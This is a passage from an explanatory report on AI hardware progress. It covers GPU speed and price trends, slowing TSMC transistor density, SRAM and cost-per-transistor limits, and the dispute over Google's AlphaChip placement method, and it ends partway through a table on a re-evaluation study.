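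The omission of design tools is therefore not evidence that they contributed nothing, but there is reason to think their contribution to the largest factor was small. Dally used Design Compiler, Synopsys's standard synthesis software, to get the circuit areas for every number format at the same process node. The 27-fold difference in area between the 32-bit and 8-bit multipliers thus comes from the length of the numbers and would exist without any improvement in the tools.

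### Huang's law

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2018 that the company's GPUs had sped up molecular simulations 25-fold in five years, compared with 10-fold for Moore's law. "There's a new law going on," he told the audience. *IEEE Spectrum* named it Huang's law, and a 2020 column in *The Wall Street Journal* popularized the name. By then the evidence came from AI instead of molecular simulations, and the column cited Dally's figure of a 317-fold gain between 2012 and 2020, the ratio of the A100 to the K20X on his chart.

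A 25-fold gain in five years is a doubling every 13 months. Huang's 10-fold figure for Moore's law is generous, since it assumes a doubling every 18 months instead of every two years.

The weakness of Huang's law is that it compares different kinds of operation. In a 2024 version, Nvidia claimed a thousandfold gain in eight years, from the P100 of 2016 to the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the P100's 19 trillion operations per second are for 16-bit numbers, while the B200's 20,000 trillion are for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Going from 16 bits to 4 usually raises the speed about fourfold, and sparsity doubles it again. Without either, the B200 would perform about 2,500 trillion operations per second, 130 times as many as the P100, and the growth rate would fall from 138% a year to about 84%. That is still twice as fast as Moore's law, partly because the P100 was the last chip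 of its line without tensor cores and partly because the B200 has two dies.

The short formats do help users, but the gain from them is a poor guide to the future, because from 4 bits, engineers can halve the length of a number only twice more before a single bit is left. The journalist Joel Hruska objected in 2020 that chipmakers had been making the easiest improvements first, and that Huang's law could not exist independently of Moore's law. The Chip Letter largely accepts the point about easy improvements and defends a weaker version of Huang's law, in which AI chips improve faster than Moore's law but by a shrinking margin.

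Dally expects further gains, but much smaller ones. In 2024 he expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware about 10 times as efficient, after a gain of 1,250 times in the previous twelve years. One of his proposals is to store each number's logarithm instead of the number itself. Multiplication then becomes addition, which needs a simpler circuit, and a 4-bit logarithm is at most 9% off, compared with 33% for a 4-bit whole number.

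### Speed and price on a like-for-like basis

Epoch AI avoids mixing number formats by measuring each one separately. In 47 chips that AI researchers used between 2010 and 2023, speed for 32-bit numbers doubled every 2.3 years. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) reports the same rate for 16-bit numbers, which is growth of 36% a year, slightly slower than Moore's law. The 17-fold gain from the K20X to the H100 is close to this rate, with a doubling every two and a half years. Tensor cores and shorter formats added one-off gains on top of this trend. On average, a chip was 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores as with ordinary 32-bit numbers, and 13 times as fast with 8-bit ones.

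Del Sozzo and colleagues arrived at a much higher rate. They collected data on 102 GPUs that Nvidia made for data centers between 2006 and 2025, and fitted an exponential trend to each property:

| Property | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit numbers | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Speed, 32-bit numbers | 51% | 1.7 years |
| Speed, 64-bit numbers | 20–40% | 2.1–3.8 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 years |
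| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Price at release | 15% | 5.0 years |
| Power | 5% | about 15 years |

These figures exclude sparsity, but the rates for speed are not fully comparable. Nvidia's older chips had no circuits for 16-bit numbers, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used the chips' 32-bit speed in the 16-bit series. They also switched from ordinary cores to tensor cores as soon as a chip had them, while Epoch AI treats the two as separate series. The higher rate therefore includes the jump from tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues justify the switch by arguing that both kinds of core compete for the same space on the chip. They also think that Epoch AI's larger collection of about 170 devices gives too much weight to chips that few developers use.

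Both choices are reasonable. The 62% rate better describes what buyers of Nvidia's best-known products received, while the 36% rate is better for judging transistors because it excludes a design change that Nvidia can make only once. The chips in the largest training runs fall between the two, becoming 41% faster each year from 2018, by which time the V100 had already brought tensor cores to the market.

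The speed of Nvidia's top chips at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for precise simulations, peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has since fallen. Nvidia has apparently used the chip space for AI number formats instead, so part of the gain in AI speed has come from serving other users less well.

Memory has improved even more slowly. Its capacity and bandwidth double about every four years in Epoch AI's data, and a little faster in the Nvidia data. Each new chip can therefore do more calculations in the time it takes to fetch a number, so it is more likely to sit idle. Engineers call this the memory wall. Software can recover some of the lost speed. Dally's slides show that programmers made A100s up to 2.5 times as fast at standard training tasks within two and a half years, without changing the chip.

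Buyers care at least as much about price, and speed per dollar has risen more slowly than speed. In an older study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, less than half as fast as Huang's law implies for speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed per dollar grew 41% a year for Nvidia's data center GPUs, the same rate as Moore's law. They could not find reliable release prices for about a third of the chips, because Nvidia negotiates privately with large customers.

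Epoch AI reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. This figure is more recent and covers what customers actually bought. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the computing power of all the chips sold by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. To compare number formats, it multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones scores the same for both. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200.

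This adjustment doesn't remove the whole advantage of short formats. Nvidia designed its B300, an updated Blackwell chip, mainly for 4-bit numbers, and it processes them about 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit ones, so its adjusted score is more than 50% higher at 4 bits than at 8. Prices also reflect more than technology. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, Epoch AI counts what the companies pay to have them made, but for Nvidia's it counts what customers pay, including Nvidia's large profit margin. The 49% rate is based on only three years of data and one change of chip generation, so it could easily turn out to be temporary.

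### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff, two computer engineers at Princeton University, had asked in 2019 how much specialized chips owe to better transistors and how much to better use of them. They gathered the data sheets of 1,612 general-purpose processors and 1,001 GPUs, and built a model that estimates a chip's physical potential from its node, size, clock speed and power. They then calculated a "chip specialization return":

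specialization return = gain in performance ÷ gain in physical potential

Chips for mining Bitcoin, for example, became 510 times as fast for their area in less than four years. Better transistors alone would have made them 307 times as fast, so the specialization return was only 1.7. The results for other types of chip were:

| Type of chip | Gain in performance | Specialization return |
|---|---|---|
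| Bitcoin miners | 510× | 1.7× |
| GPUs running video games | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× |
| Video decoders | up to 64× | below 1× for the fastest chips |
| Reprogrammable chips running AlexNet | about 24× | up to 6× |

For games, physical improvements account for at least four-fifths of the gain on a logarithmic scale, compared with Dally's 13% for AI inference. Some of the difference comes from the method, since the figure for games counts larger chips and higher clock speeds as physical improvements. The type of work also matters. In a post for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff explained that engineers had found good designs for graphics and video long ago, while neural networks were new enough that easy improvements remained. They expected these improvements to run out too, because a designer can make each one only once.

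Their measure also gives a rough upper limit on how much design tools contributed. The specialization return combines everything except the physical chip, including algorithms, programming software and "chip engineering", which covers design tools. For games, together these contributed a factor of at most 1.6 over several GPU generations, from 65 nm to 16 nm. Tools could have added more only by fitting extra transistors onto the chip, which the model counts as a physical gain. The data end before Synopsys launched DSO.ai, so the limit applies to older, conventional tools.

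From these trends, Fuchs and Wentzlaff predicted an "accelerator wall", meaning that specialized chips would stop improving soon after transistors did. They assumed 5 nm would be the last node, as an industry roadmap then projected. They estimated that by that point performance could still improve by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5 for games on GPUs, and 2.1 to 3.4 for neural networks on reprogrammable chips.

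The date was wrong, since manufacturers have moved on to 3 nm and beyond. AI chips have also improved by much more than one might expect from those figures. The B200 performs about 20 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the V100, Nvidia's leading chip when the paper appeared. This doesn't directly contradict the forecast, which did not cover neural networks on GPUs. Part of the gain also comes from the B200's second die, which makes up half of its silicon.

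The argument that improvements don't repeat has held up better. Between Dally's two lists, the factors for complex instructions and sparsity did not change. The gain from the H100 to the B200 came from numbers half as long, twice as much silicon and a process gain of only 1.2 times. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that GPUs can sustain their past growth, because shorter numbers and additional dies are short-term solutions.

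*Defying Moore* makes a more optimistic case for specialization. It presents a design for an AI chip called Galileo, with simpler cores than a GPU and a memory system that sends data to each core before the core requests it. In the paper's models, Galileo built on the old 12 nm node outperforms the A100 and the H100, which use 7 nm and 5 nm. If a manufactured chip confirmed this, the better architecture would have improved performance more than two generations of denser transistors did.

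## Transistor density before and after AI design tools

AI tools for chip design reached the market around 2020, when Synopsys launched DSO.ai. Transistor density at TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's GPUs and most other leading AI chips, has grown much more slowly since then than it did before. If such tools were taking the industry beyond Moore's law, density should have grown faster after 2020.

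### From N7 to A14

TSMC states how much denser each new node is than an earlier one. Some figures cover only logic (the circuits that calculate), while others cover a mixed chip, which AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* defines as 50% logic, 30% SRAM (fast on-chip memory) and 20% analog circuits.

| Node | Volume production | Compared with | Logic gain | Growth per year | Mixed-chip gain | Growth per year |
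|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | N16 (2015) | 3× | 44% | – | – |
| N5 | 2020 | N7 | 1.8× | 34% | – | – |
| N3E | late 2023 | N5 | 1.6× | 14% | 1.3× | 8% |
| N2 | late 2025 | N3E | 1.2× | 10% | 1.15× | 7% |
| A16 | planned for 2026 | N2P | – | – | up to 1.10× | up to 10% |
| A14 | planned for 2028 | N2 | over 1.2× | about 7% | – | – |

Most of these figures come from TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI*, a guide to its nodes. The N2 logic gain is TSMC's figure for N2P, a slightly faster version of N2 with the same design rules. WikiChip Fuse's *N3E Replaces N3; Comes In Many Flavors* (2022) reports the N3E figures from a TSMC symposium, and Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* quotes TSMC's figure for N5.

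N7 kept up with the Moore's law rate of 41% a year, but part of its gain made up for N16, which had been only slightly denser than the node before it. N5 came fairly close to that rate, and later nodes have fallen far below it. In the five and a half years from N5 to N2, logic became 1.9 times as dense and a mixed chip 1.5 times. Doubling every two years would have made both 6.7 times as dense.

The measured growth rate depends somewhat on the dates chosen. TSMC started volume production of its first 3 nm node, N3, in December 2022 and puts N3's logic density at up to 1.6 times that of N5. Measured to that date, logic density grew almost 20% a year, still less than half the pace of Moore's law. But few customers adopted N3, and N3E replaced it a year later.

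Growth in transistor density has slowed because each new manufacturing process adds less density and takes longer to arrive. Manufacturers used to introduce a new process every 18 to 24 months and now take 24 to 36 months (LaPedus, 2025, *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*). TSMC's published roadmap (2026) shows no recovery. It includes a version of the company's 2 nm process for 2028 with 2% to 3% more logic density, and a successor to A14 for 2029 that takes up 6% less area.

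Density growth might have slowed even more without AI tools, and the table cannot rule this out because no comparable manufacturer avoided using them. The older nodes are also a poor test of the tools' effect. TSMC had announced N3 by 2019, before DSO.ai existed, so the tools probably had little influence on its basic design. N2 and A14 are fairer tests, and they show the slowest growth in logic density. The figures also describe the node rather than any customer's chip, so if an AI tool packs one company's circuits more tightly, TSMC's stated gain stays the same.

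### What the stated gains measure

Angstronomics checked the N5 figure against electron microscope images of an Apple A15 chip. Designers build logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that sit in rows. On the A15 these rows are 210 nm high, and the transistors' gates, which switch the current on and off, are 51 nm apart. A formula from Intel turns these dimensions into a density by averaging two common cells:

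density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND cell ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a flip-flop ÷ its area)

A NAND cell performs a simple logical operation with 4 transistors and is 3 gate spacings wide. A flip-flop stores one bit with about 32 transistors and is 19 spacings wide. For N5 this gives

0.6 × 4/(3 × 51 × 210) + 0.4 × 32/(19 × 51 × 210) ≈ 0.000138 transistors per square nanometer

or 138 million per square millimeter. The same method gives 91 million for N7, so N5 was 1.52 times as dense, not 1.8 times, and density grew 23% a year between them instead of 34%.

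TSMC got the higher figure by comparing layouts of a whole processor core, Arm's Cortex-A72. Designers can make such a core smaller by accepting a lower speed, so the result depends on which versions TSMC compares. Comparing whole cores is arguably more realistic than using a formula based on two cells, but finished chips support the lower figure. Apple's A14, the first chip on N5, averages 134 million transistors per square millimeter. Nvidia's H100, with 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimeters, averages about 98 million on the same family of nodes. Fast chips often use larger cells, for which the formula gives about 92 million on N5.

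Even the 1.52-fold gain came only partly from smaller features. N7 requires two unused gates between neighboring cells, while N5 requires one. In the formula, the smaller dimensions account for a factor of 1.28 and the removal of one gate for a factor of 1.19. This kind of saving is called design-technology co-optimization, in which engineers change the cells and the manufacturing process together. It resembles the "cleverness" that Moore identified in 1975 and is limited in the same way, because engineers can remove the second unused gate only once.

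The figures for mixed chips are lower because the other circuits have hardly shrunk. From N5 to N3E, logic became 1.6 times as dense and analog circuits 1.1 times, while memory cells stayed the same size. TSMC's weights give

0.5 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 1.32

This describes a chip that has the 50/30/20 mix after the move to N3E. A chip that had that mix before the move would become only 1.26 times as dense, because memory would take up a larger share of its area afterward.

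### Why memory cells stopped shrinking

An SRAM cell stores one bit, usually in six transistors. TSMC's densest cell has barely shrunk since 2020. The original N3 had one that was 5% smaller, but N3E went back to the size used on N5:

| Node | Cell area (square micrometers) | Memory density (megabits per square millimeter) | Share of area occupied by cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 0.027 | 25.0 | 68% |
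| N5 | 0.021 | 32 | 67% |
| N3 | 0.0199 | – | – |
| N3E | 0.021 | – | – |
| N2 | 0.021 | 38.1 | 80% |

The last column multiplies the number of bits per square millimeter by the area of each cell, which gives the share of the space that cells fill. The circuits that read and write the cells take up the rest. The semiconductor analyst Scotten Jones (2025) applied this method to N7 in *IEDM 2025*. The cell sizes for N5, N3 and N3E come from WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), the figures for N2 come from TSMC's *Memory*, and the density for N5 comes from the technology writer Dave Lammers.

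Logic cells kept shrinking partly because engineers could remove some of their fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current through a transistor. Fukuzaki points out in *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?* that memory designers do not have this option. The densest SRAM cells already use one fin per transistor.

The transistors in a memory cell also have to meet two conflicting demands, holding a bit firmly and letting the processor overwrite it easily. Two engineers quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *SRAM Scaling Issues, And What Comes Next* say that very small cells are more likely to lose their bit when a stray particle hits them, and that shrinking cells no longer saves as much power as it used to because supply voltages have almost stopped falling.

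N2 replaced fins with nanosheets, flat ribbons of silicon that the gate surrounds on all sides. Nanosheets take up more room than fins, at about 15 nm wide compared with about 5 nm. Geert Hellings of the Belgian research institute imec estimated that the switch alone would make a memory cell 40 nm taller, so engineers had to save space elsewhere to keep the cell the same size.

TSMC increased density by using the space around the cells better. Nanosheets leak less current when off, relative to what they carry when on, so TSMC could connect 512 cells instead of 256 to each bitline, the wire that carries data in and out. More cells now share the same supporting circuits, which made the memory about 10% denser than on the previous node. However, cells already occupy 80% of the area, so even removing all the supporting circuits would increase density by only another 25%. Density also competes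 with other goals. A TSMC design in the program of the VLSI Symposium (2026) aims for low energy use and reaches 37.4 megabits per square millimeter, slightly less than the 2025 record.

Memory takes up a growing share of each chip because it hardly shrinks any more. WikiChip Fuse calculated that in a hypothetical chip of 10 billion transistors, with 40% of them in memory, memory would occupy 18% of the silicon on N16, 22% on N5 and almost 30% on N3.

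### Cost per transistor

Moore's 1965 article was about the cheapest way to make a component, and his law has failed most clearly on cost. Google's Milind Shah told a 2023 conference that cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28 nm node and stayed flat since, according to Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops 3D chips. Or-Bach predicted this in 2014 and has an alternative to sell, but others have reached similar conclusions. SemiAnalysis found that TSMC's 3 nm process raised density at best slightly more than it raised the price of a wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips.

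Whether N2 raises or lowers the cost per transistor depends on its wafer price, which TSMC does not publish. Jones estimates that a 3 nm wafer costs less than $20,000 and discusses a widely reported price of $30,000 for N2. At that price, an N2 wafer would cost over 1.5 times as much for 1.15 times the density, raising the cost per transistor by at least 30%. Jones thinks most customers will pay less than $30,000, but the price would have to be below $23,000 to keep the cost per transistor from rising.

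Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to manufacture on N5 and will cost about $11 on A16. The model combines many estimates, and Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than in the size of the increase. Factory equipment costs have also risen faster than transistor density. Equipment to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for N5 and costs $28 billion to $30 billion for N2 and A16, or 1.75 to 1.9 times as much, while a mixed chip became only 1.5 times as dense between N5 and N2. Cheaper transistors therefore cannot explain why AI chips still deliver more speed per dollar each year.

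### How much smaller transistors can get

Gates were 57 nm apart on N7 and 51 nm apart on N5. In *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, James reports a spacing of 45 nm for N3. Wiring is a large part of why cells are hard to shrink, because every transistor needs connections to the metal layers above it and thinner wires have more electrical resistance. Angstronomics considers the lowest metal layers the main obstacle to smaller cells.

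Transistors may be able to shrink further than engineers once believed. The gates in today's leading chips are 10 to 20 nm long. Engineers expected that below about 10 nm, too much current would leak through a transistor that was switched off, because electrons can tunnel through very thin barriers. But *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory* (Koch and Patel, 2025) reports that Intel has built a transistor with a 6 nm gate that switches well. This is a laboratory device, and a chip with billions of them is still a long way off.

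Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* surveys published estimates of the smallest workable transistor, which range from about 0.7 nm (roughly the size of a silicon atom) to 3 nm. Its model extends the trend in node sizes to this limit and predicts that transistors will stop shrinking around 2030. The date is doubtful because the model uses node names to approximate transistor size, and TSMC now sells a "2 nm" process whose gates are several times longer than 2 nm. Density has also grown more slowly since 2020 than the model assumes, which would delay the limit. The same article cites a 2022 industry roadmap that projected shrinking would level off around 2028, for practical as well as physical reasons.

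The next large gain in density will probably come from stacking the two types of transistor in a logic circuit instead of placing them side by side. Koch and Patel estimate this gain at about 1.5 times, which would once have taken 14 months under Moore's law. TSMC has made a simple working circuit this way. Manufacturers may later replace the silicon in the transistor's channel with materials a few atoms thick, but many roadmaps schedule this change for the 2030s, and researchers can't yet grow the materials reliably across a whole wafer.

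### More transistors in a package

Customers can still buy products with many more transistors, because manufacturers are putting more silicon into each package. Lithography machines can print at most a little over 800 square millimeters at once, a maximum called the reticle limit. To exceed it, manufacturers connect several dies, or chiplets, on a shared base.

TSMC's largest packages of this kind now cover 5.5 times the reticle limit. The company plans a package 14 times the limit for 2028, with room for about 10 large computing dies and 20 stacks of memory, and a wafer-sized system 40 times the limit for 2029. Going from 5.5 to 14 times in two years would increase package area by about 60% a year, which is faster than Moore's law and doesn't require smaller transistors.

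This helps users because data moves faster within a package than between separate ones, but it doesn't raise density. Each additional die costs the customer money and needs power. In the identity for training compute, doubling the number of dies in a package raises the speed per "chip", although the effect is much the same as buying two chips.

Stacking dies is a less clear case, because it puts more transistors above each square millimeter of the base but leaves the density of each die unchanged. AMD, for example, bonds an extra layer of SRAM to some of its processors. Hellings suggests making such memory on an older, cheaper node, since a newer one would hardly shrink it. The 1.8-fold density gain that TSMC advertises for its 2029 stacking technology refers to the connections between dies, not transistors.

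### Where AI could raise density directly

Computational lithography is one way AI could help increase transistor density. Factories print circuits by projecting light from a patterned mask onto the wafer. The light blurs the smallest shapes, so engineers simulate the result and adjust the mask until the pattern prints correctly. Nvidia reported in 2024 that its cuLitho software, which TSMC was then putting into production, ran these calculations about 45 to 60 times as fast on GPUs as on ordinary processors. Generative AI, which proposes a nearly correct mask for conventional software to finish, doubled the speed again. These speedups save time, and could help increase density indirectly if they make it practical to use elaborate masks that previously took too long to calculate.

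The potential gain from better optics seems modest at this stage. TSMC made a mixed chip 4% denser on N3P, an improved version of N3E, by adjusting the optics of its lithography machines. Even if AI were responsible for the whole gain, it would equal about six weeks of progress at the pace of Moore's law.

AI can also help engineers tune the hundreds of steps in manufacturing. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research had engineers and algorithms compete in a simulation to find machine settings that etch a hole of the right shape. The engineers made faster progress at first, while the algorithms were better at the final adjustments. Letting an expert start and an algorithm finish halved the cost of reaching the target, again without increasing transistor density.

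Patel, Koch and Xie (2024) reported from an industry conference that Intel has applied generative AI to yield, the share of chips that work. Higher yield lowers the cost per working transistor and can sometimes affect density. When TSMC replaced N3 with N3E, partly to improve yield, logic density fell from about 1.7 to 1.6 times that of N5. If better tuning had solved the yield problem, TSMC might have kept the denser design, but this would have raised density by only about 6%.

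Co-optimization of cells and process has the clearest effect on density. It contributed to the 10% gain in N2's memory density, and TSMC credits it with the 2% to 3% gain in logic density planned for 2028, without crediting AI tools. Nvidia has shown that AI can do part of this work with NVCell, a program that uses reinforcement learning to lay out standard cells. Bill Dally said in 2022 that NVCell had produced valid layouts for 92% of a cell library, and that 12% of them were smaller than human designers' versions. This is a measured density gain from AI, but only for individual cells on an existing node. Smaller cells make a whole chip denser only if engineers can also fit the wiring into the smaller space.

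## Google's AlphaChip: AI that places blocks on a chip

Google's AlphaChip works on a much larger scale than NVCell, which arranges the transistors inside a single standard cell. AlphaChip positions the biggest components of a circuit, such as memory arrays, before other software places the millions of cells around them. It is probably the best-known AI tool for chip design, partly because Google has used it for its own AI chips, the TPUs, and partly because researchers have argued for years about whether it is better than older methods.

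### The placement problem

Engineers divide a large chip into dozens of blocks and lay out each one separately. A block in a TPU has up to a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made components, and millions of standard cells. Macro placement means positioning every macro inside a fixed outline so that none overlap and the cells and wires still fit.

A good layout keeps connected components close together, because long wires use more power and delay signals. But if a designer packs everything too tightly, too many wires have to pass through the same spot and some don't fit.

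DCD's *Google uses AI to speed up chip design* puts the number of possible layouts for one chip at about 10^2,500, compared with 10^360 positions in Go. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) reports that commercial software needs hours, and sometimes more than a day, to evaluate a single design. Human experts therefore spend weeks adjusting a block and waiting for results.

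Programmers have worked on automatic placement since the 1960s, and two older methods are important for the dispute over AlphaChip. Simulated annealing, from the 1980s, starts with a layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that helps and, early on, some that hurt, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre layout. Analytical methods describe wire length with a smooth function and move all the components at once. RePlAce, a program from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), does this by treating components as electric charges that repel each other.

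### How AlphaChip places a block

Google's team described its method in the 2020 preprint and then in Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, which appeared in *Nature*. The name AlphaChip dates from 2024. The method places one macro at a time:

1. A partitioning program groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters, to keep the later calculations manageable.
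2. AlphaChip divides the block into a grid, on average about 30 squares by 30, and sorts the macros from largest to smallest.
3. A neural network takes in the circuit, the positions of the macros placed so far and the next macro, and calculates a probability for each square. The program puts the macro on the free square with the highest probability.
4. Once all the macros are in place, a simple method that treats wires as springs pulls the clusters of cells into position.
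5. The program scores the finished layout, uses the score to adjust the network, and starts again with an empty grid.

The network must handle circuits of any size and structure, so its first part is a graph neural network, which works on a diagram of components and connections. Each component starts as a short list of numbers for its type, width, height and position. The graph network calculates a similar list for each connection from the lists of the two components it joins, then updates each component's list using the average of its connections' lists. After several rounds of this, each component's list reflects its wider surroundings in the circuit.

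Reinforcement learning needs hundreds of thousands of examples, far too many to evaluate with commercial software, so AlphaChip uses a quick approximate score. For each group of connected points, it draws the smallest rectangle that contains them and adds the rectangle's width and height. If a wire joins points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), for example, its estimated length is 3 + 4 = 7. Congestion is the share of the available wiring space that the wires use up, averaged over the most crowded tenth of the grid. In the preprint, density was a fixed limit: components could fill at most 60% of any square. In tests of the code that Google later released, it is a third term in the score:

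cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

One AlphaChip layout of Ariane, an open-source processor core that Google uses as its public example, has a cost of 0.092 + 0.5 × 0.509 + 0.5 × 0.829 = 0.761. The first term, wire length, makes up about an eighth of the total.

Pre-training is the most original part of the method. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained a network to predict the scores of 10,000 layouts, 2,000 for each of five circuits. They kept the part that had learned to represent circuits, built the placement network on top of it, and trained the combined network on 20 TPU blocks. The trained network can produce a layout for a new block in less than a second, and up to six hours of further training on that block improves the layout. A network without pre-training produced worse layouts after 24 hours of training than a pre-trained one did after 12.

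### Google's results

The preprint compares AlphaChip with human experts on five TPU blocks that it had not practiced on. A commercial tool placed the standard cells and measured the results:

| Block | Wire length compared with human layout | Power compared with human layout | Delay of the slowest signal beyond its deadline (human → AlphaChip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3% | −4.0% | 136 → 84 picoseconds |
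| 2 | −6.1% | −12.1% | 75 → 59 picoseconds |
| 3 | +0.3% | −2.8% | 18 → 11 picoseconds |
| 4 | −2.3% | +1.8% | 58 → 52 picoseconds |
| 5 | −3.7% | +1.5% | 107 → 68 picoseconds |

On average, AlphaChip's layouts used 2.3% less wire and 3.1% less power than the human layouts. Most of the power saving comes from block 2, and without that block the average saving is only 0.9%. AlphaChip's worst delay was lower on every block, but the sum of all its delays was higher on three of the five.

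RePlAce produced wires 4% to 13% shorter than AlphaChip's on blocks 3, 4 and 5. But Mirhoseini and colleagues considered three of its five layouts unusable because signals arrived too late or wires were too crowded. They also ran simulated annealing 128 times per block with different settings, and it produced layouts with 14% more wire and 24% more congestion than AlphaChip's by the approximate measures.

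The *Nature* paper concluded that AlphaChip could match or beat human layouts on all the main measures in under six hours. Google has since used it in several products. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, give the number of blocks in each TPU generation, and The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports the savings in wire for two of them:

| Chip | Tape-out | Blocks placed by AlphaChip | Wire saved compared with human experts |
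|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 | 3.2% |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 | – |
| Trillium (sixth-generation TPU) | October 2022 | 25 | 6.2% |

Google also used seven AlphaChip layouts in Axion, its general-purpose processor. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek has adapted the method for its most advanced chips. Google DeepMind also says AlphaChip has made TPUs faster, but gives no figures for speed or power.

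### Criticisms and replies

The first serious criticism came from inside Google, where a second group of researchers reported in a 2022 manuscript that a better version of simulated annealing outperformed AlphaChip. Google refused to let them publish the manuscript. According to Goldie and colleagues, an internal committee had found that the experiments did not support its conclusions.

Outside researchers could not repeat the original experiments because Google kept its TPU blocks secret. The code it released in January 2022 was also incomplete. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at UCSD reconstructed the missing parts and tested the method on public designs. Simulated annealing and a commercial tool from Cadence both did better than Google's method. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reports that Patrick Madden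 of Binghamton University used the UCSD results to compare average wire lengths on 18 designs. Google's method needed 35% more wire than the placement tool RePlAce, while simulated annealing needed 17% more.

Goldie and colleagues replied that the UCSD group had left out pre-training and so had not tested their method at all. They compared this to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. They also objected that the group had used far fewer processors, stopped training too early and chosen designs for old manufacturing processes. The objection about pre-training was fair in principle, but Google had told users of its code that they could match the published results without pre-training, and it did not release a pre-trained network until August 2024.

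Igor Markov, an expert on placement software, combined the two studies in *The False Dawn* (2023) and a later journal version, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. One of his complaints was that AlphaChip had an undisclosed advantage. Google's code grouped the standard cells using component positions from a Synopsys tool, a step the *Nature* paper didn't mention. In the 2023 tests, using these positions improved important measures by 7% to 10%. Goldie and colleagues answered that AlphaChip is never given these positions when it places macros. They repeated the process without them on one TPU block, and the wires were 0.8% shorter.

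Markov also argued that the approximate score was a poor predictor of the finished chip's quality because it ignores timing. Goldie and colleagues accepted that the two were only weakly correlated but considered this normal in machine learning. They pointed out that language models also learn from a crude signal, the next word in a text.

A third complaint was that Google had never published a comparison with commercial tools. Goldie and colleagues said that the software licenses prohibit this, but described a test from May 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which tool had produced them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. This is the strongest evidence in AlphaChip's favor, but nobody outside Google can check it, and both tools have had more than six years to improve.

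Markov suggested that Google might be using AlphaChip on unimportant TPU blocks to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues called this absurd because TPUs are a multibillion-dollar project, and said they had needed a long time to win the TPU engineers' trust. Their reply is plausible, but adoption shows only that the layouts were good enough for the engineers to use, not that another tool would have done worse.

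Markov went further and accused the team of cherry-picking and misreporting. He also cited fraud allegations from a former Google employee's lawsuit against the company. Goldie and colleagues denied any misconduct. They quoted a court declaration stating that the employee had told a Google investigator he had no evidence for his suspicion.

In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the paper warning that its performance claims were in question, and began a second review. A researcher who had written a favorable commentary in the same issue retracted it. According to Goldie and colleagues, the review ended in April 2024 with an editor's judgment that there was "little that actually needs correcting". That September, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum by the AlphaChip team, with more detail on the method and the test without Synopsys's positions. Markov was unimpressed because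 the addendum's only new result came from one more secret TPU block.

Most of the people involved have something at stake. Goldie and her co-authors created AlphaChip, and Kahng helped develop RePlAce. Goldie and colleagues complain that Markov did not disclose his senior job at Synopsys or his part in writing the 2022 manuscript.

### The second test

The UCSD group then repeated its study to answer Google's objections. A journal accepted the resulting paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025.

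| Objection to the 2023 test | Change in the new test |
|---|---|
| No pre-training | Used Google's pre-trained network, and also pre-trained its own |
| 26 processes collecting experience instead of 512 | 256 processes and longer runs |
| 8 GPUs instead of 16 | Still 8, a number that Google's engineers had recommended in a 2022 paper |
| Training stopped too early | Twice as many rounds of training, with repeats when a run failed |
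| Designs for 45 nm and 12 nm processes only | Added 7 nm designs, including Google's own Ariane example |
| No peer review | Two rounds of peer review |

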